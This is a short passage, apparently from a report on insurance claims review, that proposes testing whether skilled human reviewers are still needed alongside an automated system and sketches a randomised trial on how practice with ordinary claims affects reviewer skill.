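The office could test whether it still needs skilled reviewers by giving the same escalated claims to reviewers and to the system, and having independent experts establish the right answers. The test should include new kinds of claim and bills that only look ordinary, because a system can outperform people on familiar claims and still fail on those. The office should also measure how quickly reviewers who are out of practice regain their skill. If a few days of practice are enough, it can put off retraining them until the system fails or its performance drops, provided the office would notice in time and customers could wait.

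Finding out whether practice on ordinary claims makes a difference would require a randomised trial lasting perhaps a year. One group of reviewers would handle only escalated claims, another would also get 60 ordinary claims a month, and a third would get 60 more escalated claims instead. Comparing the last two groups would show whether reviewers learn something from ordinary claims that they don't learn from extra escalated ones. At the end, all the reviewers would judge the same set of ordinary, difficult and new claims without the system's help. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent, each group would need about 1,800 test judgments, or 45 reviewers judging 40 claims each. It would need more reviewers if their abilities varied widely. An insurer with 25 reviewers couldn't run this trial alone, but several insurers could run it together.
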